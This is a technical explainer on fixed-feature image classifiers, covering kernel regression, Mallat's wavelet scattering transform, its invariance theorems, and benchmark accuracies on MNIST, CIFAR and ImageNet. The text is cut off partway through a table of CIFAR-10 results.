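# Image classifiers with fixed features: scattering transforms, random features and neural tangent kernels

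## What is a fixed-feature image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "lorry". Since about 2012 most good classifiers have been deep neural networks. A deep network turns the pixels into a long list of numbers, called features, and then turns the features into a label. Training adjusts both steps together. A fixed-feature image classifier has the same two steps, but its designer sets the first in advance, usually with a formula, and training with labels adjusts only the second. The features may come from a cascade of wavelets (small oscillating filters at several scales and orientations), a bank of random filters, or the similarity function of an infinitely wide neural network, which can be computed without building the network.

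Fixed-feature classifiers are less accurate than trained networks, by a wide margin on large datasets. Researchers build them mainly to understand deep networks, which are hard to analyse. A simpler model that shares some of their parts may show where their accuracy comes from. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) describe the goal as a model simple enough for mathematical analysis that still reaches the accuracy of more complex networks. Fixed features are also useful for small datasets, because a formula can build in the fact that a cat shifted by three pixels is still a cat, which a network would otherwise have to learn from examples. A classifier whose every feature has a written definition also looks like a candidate for a transparent model, though people disagree about whether a written definition is enough.

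### Features and readouts

Write x for an image and Φ(x) for its feature vector, a list of p numbers. The readout is the part that turns Φ(x) into class scores. A linear readout has a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c for each class c, and computes

s_c(x) = w_c · Φ(x) + b_c.

The classifier returns the class with the highest score.

The last layer of a deep network usually has exactly this form. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes, treats the last hidden layer of a network as its feature vector. But in a deep network Φ has parameters of its own, often many millions, and gradient descent (repeated small changes that reduce the error) alters them at every step. The feature vector of a given photograph therefore changes during training, whereas in a fixed-feature classifier it stays the same.

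Fixing Φ makes the fitting much easier. With the usual losses, finding the weights of a linear readout is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. However, the readout cannot restore information that Φ discards. If two images have the same feature vector, every readout will give them the same label.

### Kernels and kernel regression

A linear readout can produce complicated boundaries if it has suitable features. Hanada's example takes a single input number x and uses the features 1, x, x² and x³. A weighted sum of these is a cubic curve in x, but the fitting problem is still linear in the weights. Rich feature lists get very long, and kernels are the standard way to avoid this problem.

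A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two images and equals the inner product of their feature vectors:

k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩.

To compute an inner product, one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Kernel regression then predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the n training images x₁, …, xₙ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

The weights α solve the linear system (K + λI)α = y. Here K is the n × n table of similarities between training images, I is the identity matrix, y holds the labels as numbers, and λ ≥ 0 is a constant that limits how closely the fit follows noise. Ten classes require solving the system once per class, with the same K each time.

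An example with two features shows how the two descriptions are related. Here Φ(x) measures the strength of the horizontal edges and of the vertical edges in an image x. The training set has an image of a staircase, with Φ(x₁) = (2, 1) and label +1, and an image of a fence, with Φ(x₂) = (1, 3) and label −1. The classifier has no offset, and λ = 0.

- As a linear readout: the weights w = (0.8, −0.6) fit both labels, since 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. A new image with features (3, 1) gets the score 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so it counts as a staircase.
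- As kernel regression: the similarities are k(x₁, x₁) = 5, k(x₁, x₂) = 5 and k(x₂, x₂) = 10. Solving 5α₁ + 5α₂ = 1 and 5α₁ + 10α₂ = −1 gives α = (0.6, −0.4). The new image has similarity 7 to the staircase and 6 to the fence, and 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.8 again.

Substituting the definition of k into the formula for f gives f(x) = ⟨Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), Φ(x)⟩, which is a linear readout with w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ). In the example, w = 0.6 × (2, 1) − 0.4 × (1, 3) = (0.8, −0.6). In the other direction, Hanada starts gradient descent on the squared error from w = 0. Each step adds some multiple of each training image's feature vector to w, so w is always a weighted sum of those vectors. Hanada can then track n coefficients instead of p weights, and they stop changing when Kα = y, which is the linear system above with λ = 0. The two routes give identical predictions only if they minimise the same loss with the same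 penalty. A readout fitted with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, will have somewhat different weights, but it is the same kind of predictor.

The kernel form helps when p is very large. Hanada points out that for inputs of 100 numbers, the polynomial kernel (1 + x · x′)⁵ corresponds to about 10⁸ features. Computing it takes one inner product of length 100. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features. Φ doesn't need to be known, because a function is a valid kernel whenever the table K is symmetric and positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) for every possible set of inputs.

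Somebody still has to choose the kernel. Hanada writes that "it is safer to assume that we are not smart" and advises letting a network learn its feature map from data. Researchers can use fixed features, among other things, to measure how much learning the feature map helps.

### How fixed is fixed?

An accuracy figure for "fixed" features is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the feature map came from the training images. There are three degrees of dependence on those images.

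Data-independent features use no training images at all. Wavelets qualify, and so do random filters, since the random draw ignores the pictures.

Data-driven features use the training images but no labels and no gradient training. Many use whitening, a linear rescaling that removes correlations between pixels, which must be estimated from the training set. Others use a dictionary of small patches cut at random from training images. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) give a formal definition in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*. They write the similarity of two images x and y as k(LΦx, LΦy), where k is a predefined kernel and L shifts and rescales each feature separately, and they call the resulting kernel data-driven if Φ depends on the training set. They object that several apparently handcrafted kernels contained a data-driven step, which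 was the key to their good accuracy. Their definition of a data-independent kernel is slightly looser than "no training images at all", because L may use training-set statistics.

Features are partly learned when the labels shape some of the feature map. Zarka and colleagues keep a wavelet-based scattering transform fixed and insert one matrix after it, a dictionary of about 500,000 numbers. Gradient descent fits this matrix to the labels together with the classifier. Strictly, this is not a fixed-feature classifier, but it is a useful comparison because the learned part of the feature map is a single matrix that can be studied.

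The line between fixed and learned features is not always clear. A readout need not be linear, and in most of their experiments Zarka and colleagues use one with two hidden layers of 4,096 units, copied from an older trained network. Those hidden layers compute learned features, so a result with this readout supports a quite different claim about Φ than a result with a linear one. Designers also choose settings such as patch size and the number of scales partly because they gave good accuracy on labelled images. That isn't learning under any definition here, but it does let information from the labels influence Φ, though probably much less than fitting millions of parameters would.

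The most confusing case is the frozen network, which belongs with the trained networks because its features come from large-scale gradient training. Researchers often take a large trained network, stop changing it, and fit a linear readout on top, a test called a linear probe. Labels from the benchmark then affect only the readout, so the setup resembles a fixed-feature classifier. A frozen DINOv3, for example, still uses features that the 2025 vision model learned without labels from about 1.7 billion images, according to *Stranger Things* (2026), a study of how classifiers perform on objects in unusual surroundings.

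In the same study, a standard linear probe on a smaller DINOv3 model had a gap of 23.9 points between objects in typical and atypical surroundings. Training the readout on better images cut the gap only to 6.0 points, but the same method closed it when fine-tuning could also change the features. *Stranger Things* attributes the remaining gap to the frozen features.

### The benchmarks

Nearly all the results on fixed features come from three public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to the *CIFAR-10* page of the benchmark tracker Codesota. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but Codesota's *CIFAR-100* page lists 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. The version of ImageNet that researchers use for this purpose has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training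 images and 50,000 validation images, on which most papers report their accuracy. The photographs vary in size, and a common choice is to scale and crop them to 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 input numbers per image, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR.

The jump in size is a practical problem for fixed features in particular. The similarity table K has 2.5 billion entries for the CIFAR-10 training set and about 1.6 trillion for ImageNet's. Explicit features can also be too large. The scattering features that Zarka and colleagues compute for one ImageNet image are an array of 14 × 14 × 1,539, or roughly 300,000, numbers. A linear readout on the whole array would need one weight per number for each of 1,000 classes, so in practice people average the features over regions first.

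Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is the model's first guess. Top-5 accuracy, which is often reported for ImageNet, is the share whose true class is among its first five guesses. Random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100, and 0.1% top-1 or 0.5% top-5 on ImageNet.

Top-5 accuracy exists because many ImageNet photographs show several things but carry only one label. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, cite an estimate that about 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. They also point out that a model that answers "miniature schnauzer" plus four absurd guesses is marked correct for a miniature schnauzer, while five sensible guesses about a dog on a street can score zero. They conclude that ImageNet ranks models reliably but that the absolute accuracies do not carry over to other datasets. When other researchers rebuilt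 the dataset by the original procedure, accuracies fell by 11 to 14 points and the order of the models stayed the same. The order was also almost identical on CIFAR.

### What trained networks achieve

AlexNet is the historical reference point. This convolutional network beat its rivals on ImageNet by about 11 points in 2012 and started the turn to deep learning. Zarka and colleagues give its accuracy as 56.5% top-1 and 79.1% top-5, using the version in the PyTorch software library, while the historical table in *DINOv3* (2025) lists 59.3% top-1 for the original. On CIFAR-10, Thiry and colleagues list AlexNet at 89.1%. Papers on fixed features often treat AlexNet's accuracy as the target, but it was already a low target in 2019, since ResNet-152, a much deeper network, had reached 94.1% top-5 by then.

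| Network | Images behind the features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | the benchmark's own | 89.1% | – | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | the benchmark's own | 93.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Deformba-B | the benchmark's own | – | – | 85.4% |
| DINOv3, frozen, linear readout | about 1.7 billion, unlabelled | 99.6% | 96.0% | 88.4% |
| CoCa, fine-tuned | a large image–text collection | – | – | 91.0% |

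The best current results are close to the maximum. *DINOv3* reports 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100 for a linear readout on its largest frozen model, and Codesota lists EVA-02-L at 97.15% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet record is about 91%, with another tracker, OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, listing a fine-tuned version of CoCa, an image-and-text model from 2022, at 91.0%. Linear readouts on frozen networks reach 89.3% on ImageNet. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) announced this figure as a new best, although *DINOv3* had already listed it for a rival model, PEcore.

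A difference of one percentage point at this level means very little. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the validation images of 625 ImageNet classes and found that about 38% had more than one correct label and 4% had none. A version of EVA-02, which they call the best-performing ImageNet model, scored 90.1% with the old labels and 90.0% with the new ones, but its predictions were correct under both sets of labels for only 84.4% of the images. Gaps of 20 or 40 points, which are common between fixed and trained features on ImageNet, are far too large for label noise to explain.

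Most of the record-holding models learned from very large outside datasets. A classifier that builds its features from only the benchmark's own training images, or from no images, is more fairly compared with an ordinary network under the same restriction. On CIFAR, one option is VGG-16, a plain convolutional design from 2014. It reaches 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 72.7% on CIFAR-100 with the best training method in *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization* (2026). On ImageNet, *Deformba* (2026) reports 85.4% top-1 accuracy for a recent network after a standard 300 passes through the training set.

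## How does a scattering transform compute its features?

A scattering transform filters an image with wavelets, discards the phase of the responses and averages their magnitudes over small windows. It also treats the unaveraged magnitudes as new images and filters them again. Nothing in the procedure depends on the training images. Mallat (2011) constructed the transform and proved its main properties in *Group Invariant Scattering*. Bruna and Mallat (2012) then used it to classify handwritten digits and textures in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*. They describe it as a convolutional network because it stacks layers of filters with a nonlinear step and local averaging. But its filters come from a formula, and every layer contributes features, whereas most convolutional networks output only their last layer.

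### The wavelets

All the filters are copies of one wavelet ψ. For images this is usually the Morlet wavelet, a wave under a bell-shaped envelope:

ψ(u) = C₁ (e^{iu·ξ} − C₂) e^{−|u|²/(2σ²)}.

Here u is a position in the plane, ξ sets the frequency and direction of the wave, and σ sets the width of the envelope. The constant C₂ makes the filter's values sum to zero, so a uniformly grey patch gives no response. Bruna and Mallat use σ = 0.85 and a frequency of 3π/4 in all their classification experiments. The wavelet is complex-valued, and its real and imaginary parts are two waves a quarter of a cycle apart.

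Stretching and rotating ψ gives the whole family. Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, write it as

ψ_{j,θ}(u) = 2^{−2j} ψ(2^{−j} r_θ u),

where r_θ is a rotation by the angle θ. There are J scales, each twice as wide as the one before, and L angles spread evenly over half a turn. Half a turn is enough because the pixel values are real numbers, so a wavelet pointing the opposite way responds with the same strength. A typical choice is L = 8. One more filter, φ_J, is a Gaussian bump about 2^J pixels wide, and it picks up the slow changes in brightness that the wavelets miss.

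The transform applies a filter by convolution, written ⋆. It slides the filter across the image, multiplies the overlapping values at each position, and adds up the products. The result, x ⋆ ψ_{j,θ}, is another image, with large values wherever x has edges or stripes that match the filter's size and orientation.

### Modulus and averaging

If the photograph shifts by three pixels, so does every filtered image. Averaging over a window removes most of this dependence on position, but a nonlinear step has to come first. Without it, the positive and negative halves of the wave cancel, and the average is close to zero. Mallat notes that any linear, translation-invariant function of the wavelet responses is zero.

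That step is the modulus, |a + ib| = √(a² + b²). It keeps the strength of a response and drops its phase, which encodes the stripe pattern's position in its cycle. Mallat chooses the modulus by first requiring that the step commute with deformations, so that warping an image before or after it gives the same result. The step must also preserve the strength of each response and never push two responses further apart. Only operations that act on each position separately meet these requirements, and among them the modulus gives the smoothest output.

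The features of order 0 and order 1 are then

S₀x(u) = x ⋆ φ_J(u),

S₁x(u; j₁, θ₁) = |x ⋆ ψ_{j₁,θ₁}| ⋆ φ_J(u).

S₀ is a blurred copy of the image. S₁ is the average strength, near u, of structure at scale j₁ and angle θ₁.

The first-order coefficients S₁ are close to SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor that was already standard in computer vision. SIFT adds up the brightness gradients in a small block of pixels, separately for eight directions. Bruna and Mallat point out that S₁ gives nearly the same numbers if ψ is the derivative of a Gaussian at the finest scale, in eight rotations. With Morlet wavelets, S₁ is roughly a set of SIFT descriptors at several scales, with sharper selection of frequency and direction. Oyallon and Mallat therefore describe the full transform as an "augmented" SIFT, in which the second-order coefficients are the new part.

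### The second order

S₁ gives the average strength of a pattern in a window but not how the strength varies there. One sharp edge and a faint texture that fills the window can have the same average. The variation is still present in the modulus image |x ⋆ ψ_{j₁,θ₁}| before the averaging, so a second set of wavelets can measure it:

S₂x(u; j₁, θ₁, j₂, θ₂) = ||x ⋆ ψ_{j₁,θ₁}| ⋆ ψ_{j₂,θ₂}| ⋆ φ_J(u).

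Mallat gives the example of a sum of two waves whose frequencies are close enough to fit in the band of one wavelet. The modulus of that wavelet's response pulses at the difference between the two frequencies, like the beating of two slightly mistuned strings. A wavelet at a larger scale responds to this slow pulse.

In practice, people compute S₂ only for j₂ > j₁. The modulus image is smoother than the wavelet that produced it, so wavelets of the same or a finer scale give very small coefficients.

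Orders 3 and 4 can be computed in the same way, but less and less is left to measure. Bruna and Mallat used cubic spline wavelets to compute how the energy of an image (the sum of its squared values) divides among the orders, on average over Caltech-101, a dataset of object photographs.

| J | Window | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 pixels | 87.56% | 11.97% | 0.35% | – |
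| 3 | 8 pixels | 76.29% | 21.92% | 1.54% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 32 pixels | 44.6% | 45.26% | 8.9% | 0.61% |
| 7 | 128 pixels | 0% | 73.37% | 21.98% | 3.56% |

With J = 2 there are no order 3 coefficients, because they need three increasing scales and only two are available. With J = 3 and L = 8, order 3 would add 512 coefficients per position to capture 0.02% of the energy. *Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) also stops at order 2, because the energy decays quickly with order while the computation grows.

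An order with little energy can still improve accuracy, though. Order 2 holds only about 1.5% of the energy at J = 3, yet adding it raised Oyallon and Mallat's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly eight points. The case for stopping at order 2 therefore rests partly on experiments, and it is weaker for very large windows, where order 3 still holds a few per cent of the energy.

### An example with eight samples

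A signal in one dimension is small enough to do by hand. Take eight samples with a single spike, x = (0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and treat them as a circle, so that sample 8 comes just before sample 1. The filters are Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, applied at every position without skipping any:

- fine wavelet: (x[n] − x[n−1]) / 2
- coarse wavelet: (x[n] + x[n−1] − x[n−2] − x[n−3]) / 4
- average: the mean of four samples, so J = 2

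The fine wavelet gives (0, 4, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). These values sum to zero, which is the cancellation described above. The modulus is (0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which averages 2 over samples 1–4 and 0 over samples 5–8. The coarse wavelet gives (0, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0, 0, 0), whose modulus averages 1.5 and 0.5 over the same two ranges.

Order 2 applies the coarse wavelet to the modulus of the fine response, (0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). This gives (0, 1, 2, 0, −2, −1, 0, 0), whose modulus averages 0.75 in both windows. The same arithmetic for the signal moved one sample to the right gives the last column of this table.

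| Coefficient | Spike at sample 2 | Spike at sample 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Order 1, fine | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Order 1, coarse | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Order 2, fine then coarse | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Six of the eight coefficients are unchanged, and the other two move by 0.5. The change is this small partly because of where the spike happens to fall. One more step to the right splits the fine response across the two windows and changes its averages from (2, 0) to (1, 1). Invariance is only approximate unless the shift is small compared with the window. If the window covers all eight samples, the four coefficients are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75 wherever the spike is.

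Order 2 can distinguish signals whose coefficients match at orders 0 and 1. For example, the signal y = (0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0) has two spikes, each half the height of the one in x. Averaged over all eight samples, the coefficients of y are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. They differ from those of x only at order 2, where x has the larger value because it is more concentrated. Bruna and Mallat show the same effect in two images with equal first-order coefficients. The piecewise smooth image, which has a few strong edges, has larger second-order coefficients than the uniform texture.

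Haar wavelets make the arithmetic easy, but they are real-valued, and Bruna and Mallat warn that the modulus of a real response has a sharp kink wherever the response crosses zero. A complex wavelet such as the Morlet avoids most of these kinks and gives the smooth envelope that the restriction to j₂ > j₁ relies on.

### How many features?

The transform produces one coefficient of order 0, JL of order 1, and L²J(J−1)/2 of order 2 for each colour channel at each position. The order-2 count includes only the J(J−1)/2 pairs of scales with j₂ > j₁. With J = 2 and L = 8, the total is 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 coefficients.

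The window is 2^J = 4 pixels wide, so neighbouring positions give almost the same averages, and the transform keeps only every fourth position along each side. This leaves 8 × 8 = 64 positions for a 32 × 32 image. The transform runs on each of the three colour channels separately, which gives 81 × 3 × 64 = 15,552 features from 3,072 pixel values.

| J (with L = 8) | Coefficients per position and channel | Positions | Features of a 32 × 32 colour image |
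|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 64 | 15,552 |
| 3 | 217 | 16 | 10,416 |
| 4 | 417 | 4 | 5,004 |
| 5 | 681 | 1 | 2,043 |

*Scattering Transform Based Image Clustering using Projection onto Orthogonal Complement* (2020) reports 3,472 coefficients for a grey 32 × 32 image with J = 3, which matches the formula's 217 × 16. Larger windows give more invariance and fewer features, but preserve less information about where things are in the image.

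At J = 2 there are five times as many features as pixel values, but they contain no new information, since each is a function of the same pixels. They are also strongly correlated. Bruna and Mallat found that after a cosine transform across scales and angles, a third of the coefficients hold more than 99% of the energy for natural images. The features are useful because a linear readout can compute functions of the image from them that it cannot compute from the pixels directly. The transform processes each colour channel separately and only the readout combines them, so no feature responds to a combination of colours, such as a red edge beside a green one.

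Most people compute scattering transforms with Kymatio, a free Python package. Andreux, Angles and colleagues (2018), in *Kymatio*, describe versions for one-, two- and three-dimensional signals that run on CPUs or GPUs. The user specifies J and the image size. For J = 2 and a 32 × 32 grey image, the package returns an 81 × 8 × 8 array. It shrinks the intermediate images as it goes, because they are smooth. To save memory, it follows each chain of filters to the end before starting the next. The transform is differentiable, so a trained network can sit before or after it. Andreux, Angles and colleagues (2020) published a version that works with TensorFlow and Keras as well as PyTorch. More recently, Licciardi (2026), in *RIPPLE in Still Water*, used Kymatio with J = 3 and L = 8 to group the participants in a distributed training scheme by the kind of data they hold.

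### Why wavelets?

If the only aim were to ignore translations, the much older Fourier transform would be enough. It writes an image as a sum of waves that extend across the whole image. Shifting the image changes the phases of these waves but not their strengths, so the list of strengths, called the Fourier modulus, is exactly translation invariant.

Mallat objects that the Fourier modulus is unstable under small deformations. If an image 400 pixels wide with 100 fine stripes is stretched by 3%, the same width holds only 97 stripes. The Fourier modulus separates frequencies about one cycle apart, so the peak moves from entry 100 to entry 97 and the two feature vectors hardly overlap, though the images look almost the same. With 10 broad stripes, the peak would move only from 10 to 9.7. In general, for a wave of frequency ξ under a smooth envelope, a stretch by a fraction s changes the Fourier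 modulus by about |s||ξ| times the norm of the image. Since ξ can be arbitrarily high, no single constant bounds the change for all images.

Wavelets avoid the problem because each one covers a band of frequencies whose width is proportional to its centre frequency. A wavelet centred near 100 cycles covers tens of cycles on either side, so it responds strongly to both 97 and 100 cycles.

The Fourier modulus also discards too much information. Bruna and Mallat note that a single bright point and a chirp (a wave of steadily rising frequency) have the same constant modulus, even though they are very different signals. They also consider getting invariance by aligning every image on a landmark, such as the point where a chosen filter responds most strongly. Alignment keeps more information but has the same instability at high frequencies.

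### What the theorems guarantee

The basic result is that the transform is non-expansive. For any two images x and y,

‖S_J x − S_J y‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖,

where S_J x is the full collection of coefficients and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The proof needs only that the wavelet transform is itself non-expansive, which is a condition on the filters: at every frequency, their squared strengths must add up to at most 1. The modulus cannot increase distances either, and neither can a chain of such steps. Noise of a given size therefore changes the features by at most that size.

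If the squared strengths add up to exactly 1, and the wavelet also meets a technical condition that Mallat calls admissibility, then ‖S_J x‖ = ‖x‖ when all orders are included. The Haar filters in the example have sums of exactly 1. At the first layer, the energies of the average, fine and coarse responses to the spike are 16, 32 and 16, which add up to the original 64. Bruna and Mallat's Morlet filters have sums between 0.75 and 1, so a transform that uses them is non-expansive but only roughly preserves the norm.

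Mallat proves, again for admissible wavelets, that the distance between the features of an image and those of a shifted copy goes to zero as J grows. At a fixed J, this distance is small only when the shift is small compared with 2^J.

The deformation result is the one the transform was designed for. A deformation moves the content of the image by a displacement τ(u) that varies from place to place, turning x(u) into x(u − τ(u)). Write ‖τ‖ for the largest displacement, ‖∇τ‖ for the largest local stretching (0.01 for a 1% stretch), ‖Hτ‖ for the largest second derivative, and ‖Δτ‖ for the largest difference in displacement between two points. If τ is twice differentiable, ‖∇τ‖ ≤ 1/2 and the transform uses chains of fewer than m wavelets, then the features change by at most

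C m ‖x‖ ( 2^{−J}‖τ‖ + ‖∇τ‖ · max(log(‖Δτ‖/‖∇τ‖), 1) + ‖Hτ‖ ).

For transforms up to order 2, m = 3. If the images stay within a bounded region and 2^J is at least ‖τ‖/‖∇τ‖, this simplifies to a constant times m‖x‖(‖∇τ‖ + ‖Hτ‖), so the change in the features is proportional to the amount of warping. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, found that the proof needs a stricter limit on the stretching, 1/(2d) in d dimensions, which is 1/4 for images.

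Stretching a 32-pixel image horizontally by 1% about its centre displaces points by at most 0.16 pixels, and the displacements at the two edges differ by 0.32 pixels. With J = 2, the displacement term is 0.16/4 = 0.04 and the stretching term is 0.01 × log(0.32/0.01), or about 0.035. About half of the bound therefore comes from imperfect translation invariance when the windows are this small. The simplified form of the bound applies only to windows of at least 16 pixels.

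The theorem guarantees that a constant C exists but does not give its value, so it cannot be used to calculate a numerical bound for a particular image. It also concerns functions on a continuous plane, and applying it to a pixel grid is an approximation. If the length of the chains is unlimited, the theorem requires an infinite sum over all orders to be finite, which Wiatowski and Bölcskei think would be difficult to prove analytically. In practice, everyone stops at a low order, which removes this requirement. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) extends the deformation results beyond square-integrable functions, to functions whose q-th power has a finite integral for q between 1 and 2, and leaves the case q = 1 open.

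None of the theorems concerns classes, which is the larger gap for a classifier. Nearly all of them are upper bounds on the distance between two feature vectors. A map that sends every image to zero would satisfy the bounds for noise, translation and deformation. Norm preservation rules out that map, but it fixes only the length of each feature vector, not the distance between two of them. The signals x and y above have identical features at orders 0 and 1, so a classifier that uses only those orders must give them the same label.

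There is also no theorem about which deformations preserve the class. Bruna and Mallat point out that a handwritten 1 can be gradually deformed into a 7, so they want features that change in proportion to the deformation rather than staying the same. Mallat shows that when an image is stretched uniformly by a fraction s, its features change by at least about s/2 times the norm of the image. The readout can then learn which directions of change to disregard. Only experiments can show whether a plane in feature space separates cats from dogs.

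### Other filters and nonlinearities

Wiatowski and Bölcskei extended the theory beyond wavelets and the modulus. Each layer can have its own filters, including random or learned ones. The nonlinearity can be any function that does not stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, such as the rectifier (which sets negative values to zero), the hyperbolic tangent or the modulus. Between layers, the network can average or keep every S-th sample, but the theory does not cover max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood.

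They need one condition, which is that B and B·L′²·R² are both at most 1 in every layer. Here B is the largest sum of the filters' squared strengths at any frequency, and L′ and R are the largest factors by which the nonlinearity and the pooling, respectively, can stretch distances. Any set of filters with a finite B can be rescaled to meet this condition, so the condition excludes very little.

Under this condition, and with output filters whose response falls off at high frequencies, the features become more invariant to shifts with depth. Shifting the input by t changes the features of layer n by at most a constant times |t|/(S₁S₂⋯Sₙ), where Sᵢ is the pooling factor of layer i. If each layer keeps every second sample along each axis, the bound halves with each layer. In Mallat's transform, invariance comes instead from the width of the final window and applies equally at every order.

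Their deformation result covers images with no frequencies above some limit R₀. It bounds the change in the features by a constant times R₀‖τ‖‖x‖, provided that the stretching is at most 1/(2d). They conclude that limited sensitivity to deformations comes from the structure of the network and not from the particular filters. This is true of their bound, but their bound is weaker than Mallat's. As they note, it applies to every non-expansive map, including the one that leaves the pixels unchanged. It also grows with the displacement, so moving the whole picture by ten pixels counts as a large deformation, whereas Mallat's bound divides the displacement by 2^J. The bound is also loose for photographs with sharp edges, which contain very high frequencies, although a companion paper treats images made of smooth regions with sharp boundaries. Wavelets therefore still have a specific advantage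 in theory, for large and smooth displacements.

*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of the scattering transform for graphs and curved surfaces, and versions that use other families of filters.

### Filtering along the angle

In the transform described so far, the second set of wavelets processes the modulus image for each angle θ₁ separately, so no coefficient measures whether strong vertical and strong horizontal edges occur at the same place, as they do at a corner. Oyallon and Mallat changed the second layer to include combinations of different angles.

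They start from what a rotation does to the first layer. If the image turns by an angle α, the response to the wavelet at angle θ becomes the old response at angle θ − α, in a rotated position. In other words, a rotation acts partly as a shift along the list of angles. Wavelets handle shifts and small distortions well, so Oyallon and Mallat apply them along that list too. They stack the L modulus images of one scale into a block with three coordinates, two for position and one for angle, and filter the block with products

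ψ_{j₂,β}(u) · ψ̄_k(θ),

where ψ_{j₂,β} is the usual wavelet in the plane at scale j₂ and angle β, and ψ̄_k is a one-dimensional wavelet at scale 2^k along the angle. The modulus and the averaging over windows of width 2^J follow as before.

The transform averages only over position, so its features are not invariant to rotation. Oyallon and Mallat consider full rotation invariance too strong an assumption for photographs of objects, which mostly have a right way up, so they let the classifier learn how much rotation to ignore. Their angular wavelets cover differences in orientation of up to a quarter turn. For tasks where orientation doesn't matter, such as predicting a molecule's properties from an image of its electron density, Fichera and colleagues describe averaging each coefficient over all rotations instead. This would harm digit recognition, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

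The joint filtering doubles the number of second-order coefficients. Each colour band now has 1 + JL + L²J(J−1) coefficients per position, which is 145 for J = 2 and L = 8, up from 81. For CIFAR, Oyallon and Mallat use J = 3, which gives 409 coefficients per band at each of 16 positions, or 19,632 features for a colour image. They first convert the image from red, green and blue to one brightness band and two colour bands. They also take the logarithm of every coefficient. A change in lighting multiplies the coefficients, so after the logarithm it adds a constant, which a linear step can remove.

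## How accurate are scattering features on CIFAR and ImageNet?

Scattering features match trained networks on handwritten digits and textures. On CIFAR-10 they were about ten points less accurate than the trained networks of their time, and on ImageNet the gap is much wider. Replacing a linear readout with a nonlinear one adds roughly 8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet.

### Digits and textures

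MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One person's 3 differs from another's mostly by a shift, a slant or a bend, and the scattering transform was built to handle these changes. Bruna and Mallat used features up to order 2 with windows 8 pixels wide. They chose this width by testing on held-out training images, and it matches the largest displacements in the digits.

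Their readout was a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel. Like kernel regression, an SVM scores an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images, but it picks the weights that leave the widest margin between the classes. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two images falls off with the squared distance between their feature vectors. This classifier had an error rate of 0.43%, compared with 1.4% for the same kind of SVM on raw pixels and 0.53% for a trained convolutional network. The gap between this classifier and the network is ten digits out of 10,000, so it is safest to treat them as equal.

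The advantage is clearer with few examples. With 300 training digits, the convolutional network had an error rate of 7.18%, compared with 4.7% for scattering features with an even simpler readout. This readout fits a flat surface to the feature vectors of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose surface is nearest. It works because a small deformation moves the feature vector along a nearly straight line, so all the 3s lie close to one such surface. With 40,000 training digits, a 140-dimensional surface for each class left about 2% of the energy of the feature vectors unexplained.

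The transform also suits textures, because a patch of sand or linen has roughly the same statistics everywhere, so averaging over the whole image loses little and makes the coefficients more stable. The CUReT dataset has photographs of 61 materials under changing light and viewing angles. With 46 training images per material, Bruna and Mallat got an error rate of 0.5% using order 1 alone and 0.2% using orders 1 and 2. The best earlier method they list had an error rate of 1.53%.

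Bruna and Mallat did not expect this to carry over to photographs of objects. Images in datasets such as Caltech-101 vary in ways that no small set of geometric transformations can describe, so they thought the features would have to adapt to the training data.

### CIFAR-10, step by step

Oyallon and Mallat tested how accurately a transform based only on geometry could classify photographs. They used the same transform on CIFAR and Caltech, adjusting it only for image size, and added its components one at a time.

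| Features | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Up to order 2 | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| Up to order 2, with feature selection | 81.6% | 75.4% |
| Up to order 2, with filtering along the angle | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Up to order 2, with both | 82.3% | 79.9% |

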